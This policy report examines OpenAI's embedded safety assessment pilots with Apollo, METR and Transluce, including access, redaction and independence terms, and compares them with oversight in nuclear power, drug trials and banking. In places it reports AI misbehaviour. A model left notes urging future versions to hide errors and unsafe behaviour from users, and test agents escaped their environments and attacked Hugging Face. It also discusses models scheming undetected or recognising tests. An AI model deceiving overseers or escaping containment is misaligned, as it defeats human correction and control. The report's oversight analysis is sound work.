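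Unlike the others, Goodfire's researchers are mostly helping OpenAI and only secondarily reporting on it, though they may well make the company's models safer. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thought their role looked a lot like contract work.

### How Apollo's pilot works

Apollo wants to know whether models ever try to undermine the mechanisms that keep them or their successors under control. OpenAI has already seen similar behaviour in its model GPT-5.6 Sol, which during training began leaving notes that advised future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

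The pilot tests four claims. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argues that a developer must be able to make all of them with confidence before it can safely continue:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it while the company was using them internally.
4. Someone would detect the reasoning behind it.

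These claims need different evidence. For the first, OpenAI will provide relevant code, training data and records of reinforcement learning runs, including the model's available reasoning and the rewards it received. Apollo can then run two checks that an outsider with only the finished model could not. It can look for cases in which the model hid something from its overseers and see whether it was rewarded for doing so. It can also test checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, to find out when a behaviour appeared.

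The third claim is much harder to check because it is a claim that something never happened. Apollo can search the records it receives, but it cannot rule out an attempt in records it does not receive. Even a complete search would miss attempts that left no visible trace, so the fourth claim matters a great deal. If models can plan subversion without writing anything suspicious, a clean set of records is weak evidence of good behaviour.

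Apollo will publish one report on training and another on testing, internal use and detectability. In each, Apollo will describe its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it could not assess.

### What the assessors agreed to

OpenAI and each assessor set the limits of the assessment in advance. Apollo can examine only agreed claims, models and periods. METR can investigate anything within one training run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is "less expansive" than the assessment METR had proposed in October. These limits make the work manageable for a small team, but an assessor could do an excellent job on one training run and never see a hacking test on a different model, such as the one that started the trouble at Hugging Face.

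Transluce's terms for working on site are the most detailed. Its staff will use devices and a temporary workspace provided by OpenAI, and will have access to a handful of models, including at least one available only inside the company. They can read raw chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can request more during the assessment, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs.

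Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information just because it looks bad. But a record can be both damaging and sensitive, and Apollo may have no way of knowing why OpenAI withheld it.

OpenAI has more say than the assessors over who talks to whom. Transluce's embedded staff need OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reported that if an employee OpenAI has not chosen approaches Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with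 a complaint about a manager would probably hesitate to approach Apollo, especially weeks after three colleagues lost their jobs over contact with outsiders.

Apollo also cannot publish a claim based only on what an employee says. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week in October, Apollo must either establish the fact independently, perhaps from the monitor's logs, or get OpenAI to confirm it in a formal statement, called an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions.

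This is a reasonable way to keep gossip and misunderstandings out of a public report. It also gives the engineer some protection, because Apollo does not have to quote anyone. But it works badly for evidence that exists only in people's memories, such as whether managers discouraged staff from raising concerns, because OpenAI would have to attest to its own bad conduct.

Before publication, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot object to a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce has a similar right, which is a clear improvement on the summer's pilot. However, Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so it could not tell the public if one of them turned out to be deceptive. Yet Apollo's case for embedded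 evaluation rests largely on the dangers of unreleased models.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. Disagreements about access or redactions go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee, and Transluce can also take concerns directly to the committee if necessary. This direct contact may turn out to be the most valuable term. The committee can stop a launch, which the assessors cannot, but it depends on OpenAI's staff for information. Transluce can give it some evidence that executives have not filtered.

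OpenAI's protocols also cover conflict disclosures and "cool off" periods. A cooling-off period normally bars someone who leaves one organisation from taking certain jobs at another for a time. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend such periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors. An assessor who hopes to join OpenAI next year has a reason to be lenient, and one who moves to a competitor could take OpenAI's secrets there.

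Rules for individuals do not address conflicts of interest between organisations. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but an assessor is in an awkward position if its client might buy it, whatever its staff intend.

### The dispute over employee-like access

The assessors do not claim to have the access Altman promised. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Korbak, one of the researchers OpenAI fired, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He argued that embedded auditing works only if the auditors have an employee's access and are not just hired for a specific job.

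Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, made the most concrete criticism. She said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, who "help you find your blind spots", and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. The run-up to the Hugging Face attack supports her criticism, because staff saw warning signs and misjudged them. An outsider might have objected if they had read the staff's discussions at the time, but would probably not have known about them with access only to agreed training records.

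Mother Jones objected to the differences between the assessors' terms. A company that negotiates separately with each evaluator can give the most access to the one it finds easiest to work with. Brundage and colleagues recommend standardised terms partly to stop developers from shopping for favourable auditors. However, the four assessors have different jobs, and an interpretability researcher does not need the same records as someone reviewing tests for deception.

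OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models, which it chose because they mattered most for checking the relevant safety claims. Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights.

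These replies make a decent case for the pilots but not for the claim that OpenAI has kept Altman's promise. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI may well be right that the agreements satisfy the White House Accord, but he noticed that the announcement did not mention Altman's stronger pledge of 12 September. He was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible assessors without being forced to, and he hoped the pilots would lead to something better.

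There are good reasons to start with less than full access. Slack messages contain personal matters and trade secrets that have nothing to do with safety, and a team that has never worked inside a company may use limited records better than unlimited ones. OpenAI could have given these reasons in September and promised less. Both OpenAI and Transluce have said they intend their follow-up, planned for early 2027, to be broader and deeper, so it will be a fair test of whether OpenAI means to widen access.

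### Anthropic's own pledge

Some coverage credited OpenAI with acting first, overlooking the agreement with METR that Anthropic had already announced. In mid-November, a month after that announcement, TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* said that the idea had come from Anthropic but that OpenAI seemed to be the first to put it into practice.

Under that agreement, METR has employee-level access and Anthropic cannot veto its findings, so on paper Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI towards what both chief executives promised. Anthropic's paid arrangement with Accenture is a less convincing check because the two companies have business ties.

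METR and Anthropic already knew each other well. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists assessments done in partnership with developers, from GPT-4 and an early Claude model in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Familiarity helps an assessment start quickly, though it may also discourage bluntness.

METR will now work with both companies on different terms, which should allow a useful comparison. If its staff find something at Anthropic by reading documents that OpenAI would not have shown them, outsiders will better understand the value of employee-level access. If they find nothing extra, OpenAI's narrower arrangement will look more reasonable.

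### How much assurance the pilots can give

Brundage and colleagues offer a way to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. They define frontier AI auditing as outsiders rigorously verifying developers' safety and security claims, and evaluating their systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information. Not every author endorses every claim in the paper, and some work at Apollo, METR and Transluce, which stand to gain if audits become common.

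They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. At the higher levels, auditors assume less and examine the whole company.

- AAL-1 was the best that existing practice could offer in January 2026. The paper recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI generally.
- AAL-2 involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a more complete view of risk across the company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
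- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

Apollo's pilot probably belongs between the first two levels, closer to AAL-1. The best argument for a higher rating is its access to training records, rewards and checkpoints, which goes well beyond testing a model before release. But Apollo still relies a good deal on OpenAI, which chooses the employees, agrees to the models and periods, and must attest to any staff statements that Apollo cannot prove itself.

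The pilot's narrow subject is another reason not to rate it AAL-2. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, social harms such as addiction or self-harm, and how a company makes safety decisions. Apollo is studying one kind of unintended behaviour. The other three assessors' work gives a fuller picture of how OpenAI trains and monitors its models, but reveals little about whether a foreign spy could steal one or whether ChatGPT is harming lonely teenagers.

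METR's access at Anthropic removes one obstacle to AAL-2, but the rating would also depend on how much of the company METR examines. Even employee-like access would fall well short of AAL-4, because a company determined to deceive its auditors could also hide the worst records from most employees.

Any rating would also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as models and software change. They recommend that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, withdraw it when those conditions change, and review again after major releases or serious incidents. OpenAI could easily carry out a new training run or change its monitors during Apollo's four months, and Apollo's reports may describe models that OpenAI has already replaced.

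## Safety oversight bodies in nuclear power, medicine and banking

OpenAI's assessors had to negotiate access one agreement at a time because no standard terms for embedded evaluation exist yet. Older industries settled many of the same questions decades ago, often after people had died or lost a lot of money. Nuclear plants, drug trials and banks all have bodies meant to notice dangers the people in charge might miss or play down.

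### Review boards and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American nuclear plants typically have a safety review board made up of senior company staff and outside experts. The members meet periodically, read reports on leaks, repairs and rule breaches, and advise the executives responsible for the plant. The board is more like an AI company's advisory board than a regulator, since the executives can reject its advice.

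In 1979, after a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, nuclear power companies added another kind of reviewer by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The utility executive Bill Lee later said the accident had taught companies that obeying regulations did not necessarily make them safe, and that "we're all held hostage by the performance of the weakest among us" (NEI Insight, 1999).

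INPO writes standards for running a plant and sends teams, which include staff from other plants, to check whether operators meet them. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), INPO gives operators report cards and relies mainly on peer pressure to enforce its standards. An operator must also belong to INPO to buy a policy from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's mutual insurer, and INPO's findings affect the premiums. In one case, INPO leaked damning information about a plant's owner to the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the owner's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

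The companies created no effective safety body of their own until after the Three Mile Island accident. The law had required them since 1975 to share the cost of a major accident, but they would have paid only after one happened. They also had liability insurance, which did not prevent the meltdown. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests that a mutual, which its policyholders own, handles shared risks better than an ordinary insurer. It also reports the view that INPO works only because companies fear stricter regulation if it fails.

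INPO's contribution to plant safety is hard to separate from that of regulation, which tightened at the same time. In 2009 an industry witness told the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee that radiation from American commercial plants had injured no member of the public in over 50 years. This is a good record, but more than 20 of those years came before INPO existed.

### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

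In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a cavity about the area of a paperback cover in the reactor's steel lid. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors, calls it the most serious safety issue at an American commercial nuclear plant since Three Mile Island.

The water in this kind of reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. At Davis-Besse, water had leaked through a crack in one of the metal nozzles that pass through the lid, and the acid had eaten through 6.63 inches of steel. That left only a thin stainless-steel liner to contain the pressure, which it was not designed to do. If the liner had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water.

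The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* describes years of warning signs. Staff cleaned acid off the building's air coolers 28 times between November 1998 and February 2002 while the reactor was running. From May 1999, filters that normally lasted a month were also collecting a reddish-brown dust, which a laboratory identified as iron oxide, or rust. Several groups looked at the problem:

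- The plant's independent safety engineering group reviewed the response to the leak in August 1999. It found some weaknesses but judged the response appropriate overall. The company disbanded the group the next year and gave its work to the quality assurance staff.
- Quality assurance staff praised the "aggressive cleaning" of the lid in 2000. They had read a written record of the work but had not looked at the lid or the videotapes. Workers had in fact left some of the acid in place, partly to keep to the schedule.
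- The Nuclear Review Board, the plant's safety review board, pointed out in 2001 that an active leak was fouling the air coolers. The staff already knew this.
- The NRC's senior inspector at the plant learned in 2000 that there was acid on the lid, but did not follow it up or tell his supervisor. NRC officials regarded Davis-Besse as a "good performer" and were busy with other plants.

Someone at the plant knew how to interpret these signs. In May 2001 a Davis-Besse engineer gave a talk about an earlier case in which acid had dissolved the fasteners on a valve. One lesson was that red or brown deposits meant serious corrosion, and the last slide read "May your boric acid always be white!" A photograph of the lid taken in 2000, which officials showed at an NRC public meeting (2002), had red deposits running down it.

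After dangerous cracks were found in another plant's nozzles, the NRC asked operators of the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of 2001. The operator of Davis-Besse wanted to wait until spring 2002. The NRC began preparing an order to shut the plant down, then accepted a compromise that let the plant run until 16 February 2002.

The task force concluded that the damage was preventable and made 51 recommendations to the NRC, whose senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* page.

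Another reviewer at Davis-Besse would probably not have helped much without inspecting the reactor lid in person. Auditors who all read the same paperwork can all make the same mistake. Staff at Davis-Besse saw warning signs and misjudged them, as did OpenAI's staff before the attack on Hugging Face.

### Data monitoring committees

In a large drug trial, doctors give some patients the new drug and others a placebo or an existing treatment. If the trial is double-blind, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting which. The sponsor, the company paying for the trial, normally does not know either, because executives who saw promising early results might be tempted to end the trial while the results still favored the drug.

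In a clinical trial, a data monitoring committee of independent doctors and statisticians checks whether the drug is killing patients. A separate statistician gives this small group interim results showing which treatment each group of patients received. The committee then advises the sponsor to continue, change or stop the trial, using rules that it and the sponsor agreed on before seeing any results.

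These rules matter because looking at the data repeatedly makes a false positive more likely. Researchers often call a result significant if a difference at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time when the drug has no effect. A single look at the end of the trial therefore has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the committee instead looks five times, at equal intervals, and stops as soon as a result passes the 5% test, random variation has five opportunities to produce a false positive, and the chance of one rises to about 14%. With ten looks it is about 19%.

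Statisticians deal with this by setting a stricter threshold at each look, so that the overall chance stays at 5%. The table shows two standard ways to do this for five looks. To stop the trial, the committee needs a result less likely to occur by chance than the figure shown.

| Look | Pocock boundary | O'Brien–Fleming boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.8% |
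| 4 | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 (final) | 1.6% | 4.1% |

The Pocock method uses the same significance threshold at every analysis, which makes it easier to stop a trial early. The O'Brien–Fleming method requires very strong evidence at first but keeps the threshold for the final analysis close to the usual 5%. Committees commonly accept weaker evidence when a drug seems harmful, because patients could die if the trial continues.

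### How a committee stopped torcetrapib

Pfizer's drug torcetrapib raised "good" cholesterol, and the company hoped it would prevent heart attacks. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reports the main trial. According to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010), 7,533 patients took torcetrapib with the cholesterol drug atorvastatin, and 7,534 took atorvastatin with a placebo. Pfizer planned to follow them for an average of four and a half years.

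The trial's monitoring board reviewed major events every month. Pink Sheet's *Pfizer Terminates Torcetrapib Program* (2006) reported that on 1 December 2006 the board saw that 82 patients taking torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 in the other group. The board advised stopping the trial. The steering committee passed the warning to Pfizer, according to Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007), and Pfizer ended the drug's development on 2 December. Half the patients had been in the trial for less than 550 days.

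If torcetrapib had no effect on survival, a split in deaths at least as uneven as 82 to 51 would occur about 1% of the time in a single comparison. That result would not meet the early O'Brien–Fleming thresholds for declaring a drug beneficial, but it is alarming as evidence of harm. The board had also seen more heart problems and cancers among patients taking torcetrapib.

Pfizer's executives appear not to have expected this. Earlier that week, one of them had told investors that the company was preparing to apply for approval, Patient Care Online reported. People with such a large stake in a drug are poorly placed to judge whether a few dozen extra deaths are due to chance, so it was fortunate that the executives did not have to. Pfizer accepted the advice within a day, so the case does not show what would have happened if it had resisted.

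### Audit and risk committees

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and other American companies. The act requires listed companies, including banks, to have an audit committee of independent directors, who may not take consulting fees from the company. The committee chooses, pays and supervises the outside auditor, and must give employees a confidential way to complain about the accounts. It can hire its own advisers at the company's expense. An audit committee therefore has sources of information that don't depend on the chief executive.

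After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required large banking companies to have a risk committee as well as an audit committee. At least one member of the risk committee must have experience managing risk at a large, complex firm. While the audit committee mainly checks whether the accounts are accurate, the risk committee considers what could ruin the bank, such as a rise in interest rates or a rush of withdrawals.

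Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023. It had put a great deal of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Many of its customers came from the same industry and had deposits too large for government insurance to cover fully, so they had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

The Federal Reserve (2023), which supervised Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), called the bank's failure a "textbook case of mismanagement". It said the bank's leaders had failed to manage basic risks, the directors had failed to hold them accountable, and the Federal Reserve's own supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. SVB had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed, three times the average for similar banks, according to Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023).

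Silicon Valley Bank's failure suggests that a legally required committee is not enough to solve the problem. Bankers have understood interest rate risk for generations and can measure it well. Supervisors told the bank about many of its weaknesses but did not make it fix them in time. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended guidance that would make supervisors assess future risks as well as current financial indicators.

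The Federal Reserve examines regional banks partly according to how risky they seem, to reduce the burden on the safer ones. This is a sensible use of limited staff, but a regulator that relies on reputation may give too little scrutiny to the companies that need it most, as the NRC did with an Ohio plant it considered a "good performer".

### What AI oversight bodies usually lack

The monitoring board in Pfizer's trial, DeepMind Health's panel and Axon's ethics board could only give advice. Pfizer dropped a major drug within a day of the monitoring board's advice, while Axon announced its armed drones over its ethics board's objections. The monitoring board had several advantages over the other two bodies.

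The board monitoring Pfizer's trial had a defined set of evidence to review, including data on deaths, so nobody at Pfizer had to decide each month whether its members could see that data. Meta, by contrast, can refuse some of its Oversight Board's requests for information.

Drug trials also have thresholds that everyone accepts before the results come in. AI companies' safety frameworks contain thresholds too, but OpenAI had not published its standard for Critical safeguards when it needed one for Astra. When a company writes a standard that late, people may suspect that it fitted the standard to the model it wanted to release.

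Finally, Pfizer could not sell torcetrapib without approval from a regulator, the Food and Drug Administration, which would have seen the same deaths. An American AI company that ignores its advisers does not need any federal agency's approval to release a model.

Audit committees also have a *legal basis*, so a company cannot abolish its committee after a disagreement. AI companies have largely been free to choose whether to have a safety committee at all. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic only 25% for board-level oversight of risk, because its directors had a role but no designated risk committee. Anthropic has since promised to have one by signing the voluntary White House Accord. A committee alone does not ensure safety. Boeing's satisfied a court, but a door plug still came off one of the company's planes.

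Several authors want to apply parts of these systems to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), which surveys such proposals, finds that writers on domestic safety rules are fairly optimistic about them. One of these writers, Akash Wasil, proposes "affirmative safety", under which a developer must show that certain risks are below preset limits and the regulator does not have to prove danger. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends that auditors assess a developer's safety culture, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does on visits to nuclear plants. The auditors would ask what employees think about risk, how well they communicate and whether safety work gets enough resources. Such an audit might have found the strain on engineers at Davis-Besse, where engineering staff fell from 218 to 123 in ten years.

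*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes an arrangement much like a clinical trial's stopping rules. A single national project would build AGI, with a board that gets its authority from Congress. Reaching certain "tripwire capabilities" would halt development until staff had put effective safeguards in place. Any worried employee could also trigger a short pause, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. Before training resumed, the technical staff would have to convince the board that it was safe to continue.

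A similar rule for escapes from test environments would have been useful at OpenAI in July 2026. Before restarting the hacking tests, staff would have had to explain to directors why the agents could not get out again.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* favours requiring AI developers to buy insurance, preferably from a mutual they own together. The mutual could inspect its members as INPO does, and careless developers would pay higher premiums. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, might be the beginning of an INPO for AI, but according to the paper it has "a very long way to go".

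### Where the comparison breaks down

Safety overseers in other fields can rely on measurements, but no comparable measure exists for the chance that an AI model will cause a disaster. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, a simple measurement could have shown that the reactor lid was too thin. The board monitoring a clinical trial can count deaths. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive a year of reasonably foreseeable losses with 99.5% confidence, which corresponds to failing about once in 200 years. By contrast, Paul Christiano's figures for the risk of losing control of AI were subjective estimates. Another qualified person could give much lower ones, and neither could use a test to prove the other wrong. Brundage and colleagues propose assurance levels, but these grade how far to trust an audit, not how dangerous a model is.

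*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers an objection to international oversight: governments broadly agreed about nuclear dangers when they founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, but they do not agree about AI. It replies that independent tests can supply evidence about particular risks, such as how much a model helps someone carry out a cyberattack. It also notes that the agency's inspection rules at first covered only research and small power reactors, and were expanded later.

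This is a fair answer to the claim that nobody can begin until everyone agrees. Some AI risks are also easier to measure than others, and hacking skill is probably among the easier ones. But a board still has to turn test results into a decision. If a new model completes a simulated attack in 30% of attempts, up from 10% for the old one, the board would need to know how many real attacks the increase would cause and decide how much harm to accept in return for the model's benefits. Drug researchers answer the equivalent question by comparing patients who were randomly given the drug with patients who weren't, but a board can't run that kind of trial on a model's release to the whole world.

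An AI developer that patches and retests a model until it passes is more likely to get a safe-looking result by chance, just as repeated looks at a trial can make a useless drug seem to work. Statisticians can correct for this when they know how many looks there will be and what will be measured each time. AI developers often change the model, the test and the safeguards between attempts, so no simple table of boundaries would apply. Unlike physical equipment, a model may also recognise that it is being tested.

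A monitoring board also learns from harm that has already happened. By the time the board stopped the torcetrapib trial, 31 more patients had died in the group taking the drug than in the control group. The harm was terrible, but it was limited to one trial, and stopping the trial probably saved many later patients. A committee trying to prevent a catastrophe that happens only once cannot wait for deaths to accumulate before it acts.

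Insurers face the same lack of experience. They can often price known risks but struggle with unforeseen ones, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, which puts the upper limit of commercial cover at $20 billion. Brundage and colleagues cite a Financial Times report that insurers were retreating from AI cover as the risk of multibillion-dollar claims grew. If insurers will not cover a risk, they cannot charge careless developers higher premiums for it.

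Nuclear operators could also cooperate more easily than AI developers can. In 1979 most American electric utilities had a monopoly in their own area, so a company lost little by helping a plant in another state. AI developers compete directly for customers and researchers, and have good reason to hide their methods from a rival's inspectors. Competition law could also discourage them from agreeing on safety practices, although a government mandate might protect them. However, a disaster at one developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring strict rules for every company. The same risk persuaded nuclear companies to cooperate, but only after a partial meltdown.

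## How members, powers and access compare across the cases

AI companies have mostly written new terms for each oversight body, so the terms vary widely, whereas drug trials and banks have standard kinds of oversight committee. The table compares twelve of the AI companies' bodies. It leaves out the panels at SAP, Salesforce and HireVue because those companies have published too little about their terms. "Not public" marks a term the company has kept private, and a dash marks a point left open.

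| Body | Who chose the members | Pay | Strongest power | Access to information | Right to publish | How it ended or stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's ethics board, promised in 2014 | Not public | Not public | Reportedly, control of any AGI technology | Not public | None announced | Lapsed or continued without an announcement |
| DeepMind Health's panel, 2016–2018 | DeepMind | None, then £6,157 a year | Advice | Unredacted contracts; could hire its own experts | Yes; notice required from 2018 | Closed when the unit moved to Google |
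| Google's external council, 2019 | Google | None | Advice | None announced | Google planned a summary report | Google closed it before it met |
| Google's Responsible Innovation team, 2018 to about 2024 | Google | Salaries | Advice to executives | Products before launch | Reports went to managers | Google broke it up |
| Axon's ethics board, 2018–2022 | Axon, then existing members | $5,000 a year plus $5,000 a meeting | Advice | Briefings on unreleased products | Yes, once Axon had made a product public | Disbanded after nine members resigned |
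| Microsoft and OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, by 2022 | The two companies | — | Approval before release | Relied on Microsoft to report its tests | — | — |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, since 2023 | The chief executive or a delegate | Salaries | Recommendation | Reports on tests and safeguards | Reports go to executives and directors | In place |
| Meta's Oversight Board, since 2020 | Meta at first, now mainly the members | Reportedly six figures | Binding rulings on posts | A file on each case; Meta can refuse more | Yes | Has money through 2028 |
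| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, since 2024 | The OpenAI Foundation's board | — | Halting a release | Briefings on major releases; can ask for more | — | In place under agreements with two states |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, since 2023 | Existing trustees, in consultation with Anthropic | No financial stake | Electing and removing most directors | — | — | In place |
| METR at Anthropic, since October 2026 | Anthropic chose METR | None | Publication | Employee-level | Yes, with narrow redactions | Under way |
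| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Transluce, with OpenAI's approval | None | Publication, and reports to the Safety and Security Committee | A few models and agreed records | Yes, except on internal-only models | Six weeks planned |

### Choosing and keeping members

In almost every case with published terms, the company under review chose the first members or had a large say in the choice. The bodies differ more in how later members were chosen. Existing members of Axon's ethics board ratified new ones, and Meta's Oversight Board and Anthropic's trust largely choose their own new members. DeepMind kept the final say over appointments to its health panel until the panel ended.

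Short terms can give a company control without open conflict. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group serve for a year, so the chief executive can remove a difficult member by not reappointing them. Embedded assessors are in a similar position. Transluce hopes to follow its six weeks at OpenAI with a fuller assessment in early 2027. OpenAI would have to agree to this, so Transluce has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

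The size of members' fees seems to matter less than who controls the money. Schuett and colleagues cite a report that members of Meta's Oversight Board earn six-figure salaries, yet the board's members publicly rebuke Meta. An Axon member could earn $15,000 by attending both of the year's meetings, and nine members gave up that pay.

Equity is more worrying than fees because its value depends on the company's success. Jared Kaplan became Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024. In September 2026 he held about 242 million shares, counting certain options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. He would lose roughly $240 million for every dollar the share price fell. He may have judged every model honestly, but no adviser in the table had nearly as much to lose from a delay.

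### Evidence that such ties sway judgement

The strongest evidence comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat requires highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment on 473 of these plants. Half kept the usual system. For the other half, the researchers changed four things:

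- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat fee from a central pool.
- They sent a technical agency to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, they tied auditors' pay to accuracy.

Under the usual system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new terms cut false reports by 80%, and the plants then reduced their pollution. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new terms, which suggests that the usual system caused the false reports, rather than a few dishonest auditors.

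The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show the separate effect of random assignment or the central pool. Smokestack emissions are also easier to re-measure than a model's willingness to deceive. But the result is a warning for Illinois, whose law will have AI developers hire their own auditors from 2028. Gujarat's rules had safeguards too, limiting an audit firm to three consecutive years at a plant and letting the regulator strike off auditors who cheated. None of the bodies in the table has members or assessors assigned and paid by an independent agency.

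The evidence from medical panels is less clear. Expert committees advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on whether to approve drugs, and some members have ties to drug companies. Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, compared members' financial interests with their votes. The Incidental Economist's *Doctors’ Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* reports that she examined 15,739 votes at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. On average, 13% of a committee's participants had a reported interest in a company whose product was under review.

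Members with ties to only one company seemed to favour it, while members with ties to several did not, according to the Milbank Memorial Fund (2016), which publishes the journal. This may be because someone paid by several rivals has less to lose by offending one of them. If the same holds for AI, an evaluator that works with several developers should be freer to criticise a developer than one with a single client.

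*Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, another study of these committees, found only a weak link between conflicts and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. Under a broader definition, members with conflicts were less likely to vote for approval. Members' expertise and other characteristics explained their votes better than conflicts did. Neither study assigned ties at random, and the experts companies want to hire may differ from the rest. Financial ties to drug companies probably sway some votes, but they do not reliably predict a member's vote.

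Much of the research on AI ethics comes from people with ties to the industry. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) examined the funding of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 49 who had published on AI ethics since 2015, 33 had disclosed enough to classify. Large technology companies had directly funded 19 of these 33 (58%), and 32 had some financial tie to such companies if past jobs and graduate funding are included.

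These figures cover only four elite universities, and they measure ties rather than bias. The paper's tables show that companies had directly funded 58% of all AI professors, so the companies did not single out ethicists. Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove that the companies meant to influence anyone, but they argue that money can shape which questions researchers ask even when nobody intends it to. Google made a similar argument when it questioned the work of a critical campaign group because its rival Oracle had funded the group.

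Evidence from other fields makes the concern plausible. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) cites a review of nutrition studies in which those fully funded by industry were seven times more likely to reach favourable conclusions than those with no industry funding.

Abdalla and Abdalla prefer cutting or severely limiting financial ties over merely disclosing them. Applied to an AI oversight body, this rule would exclude nearly every ethics researcher in their sample. It would also leave the body dependent on companies for access. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that technology companies control the data that scientists need to study their products. Even an unpaid evaluator such as METR needs developers to give it access.

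### Recusal and representation

A member with a conflict of interest can step aside from a decision. This works best when the conflict concerns a single decision, such as when a director's other company is waiting for a particular model. It works badly when a member holds equity in the company, because nearly every decision about safety can affect the share price. Recusals can also leave a small body with few people to decide. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had four members in September 2024, so two recusals would have left only two.

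Members also need to understand what they are reviewing, but the people best able to interpret a test result are rarely those most likely to be harmed. Google and Axon both faced complaints that they had chosen experts and left out affected groups. FDA committees address this by including a patient representative and a consumer representative alongside the scientists.

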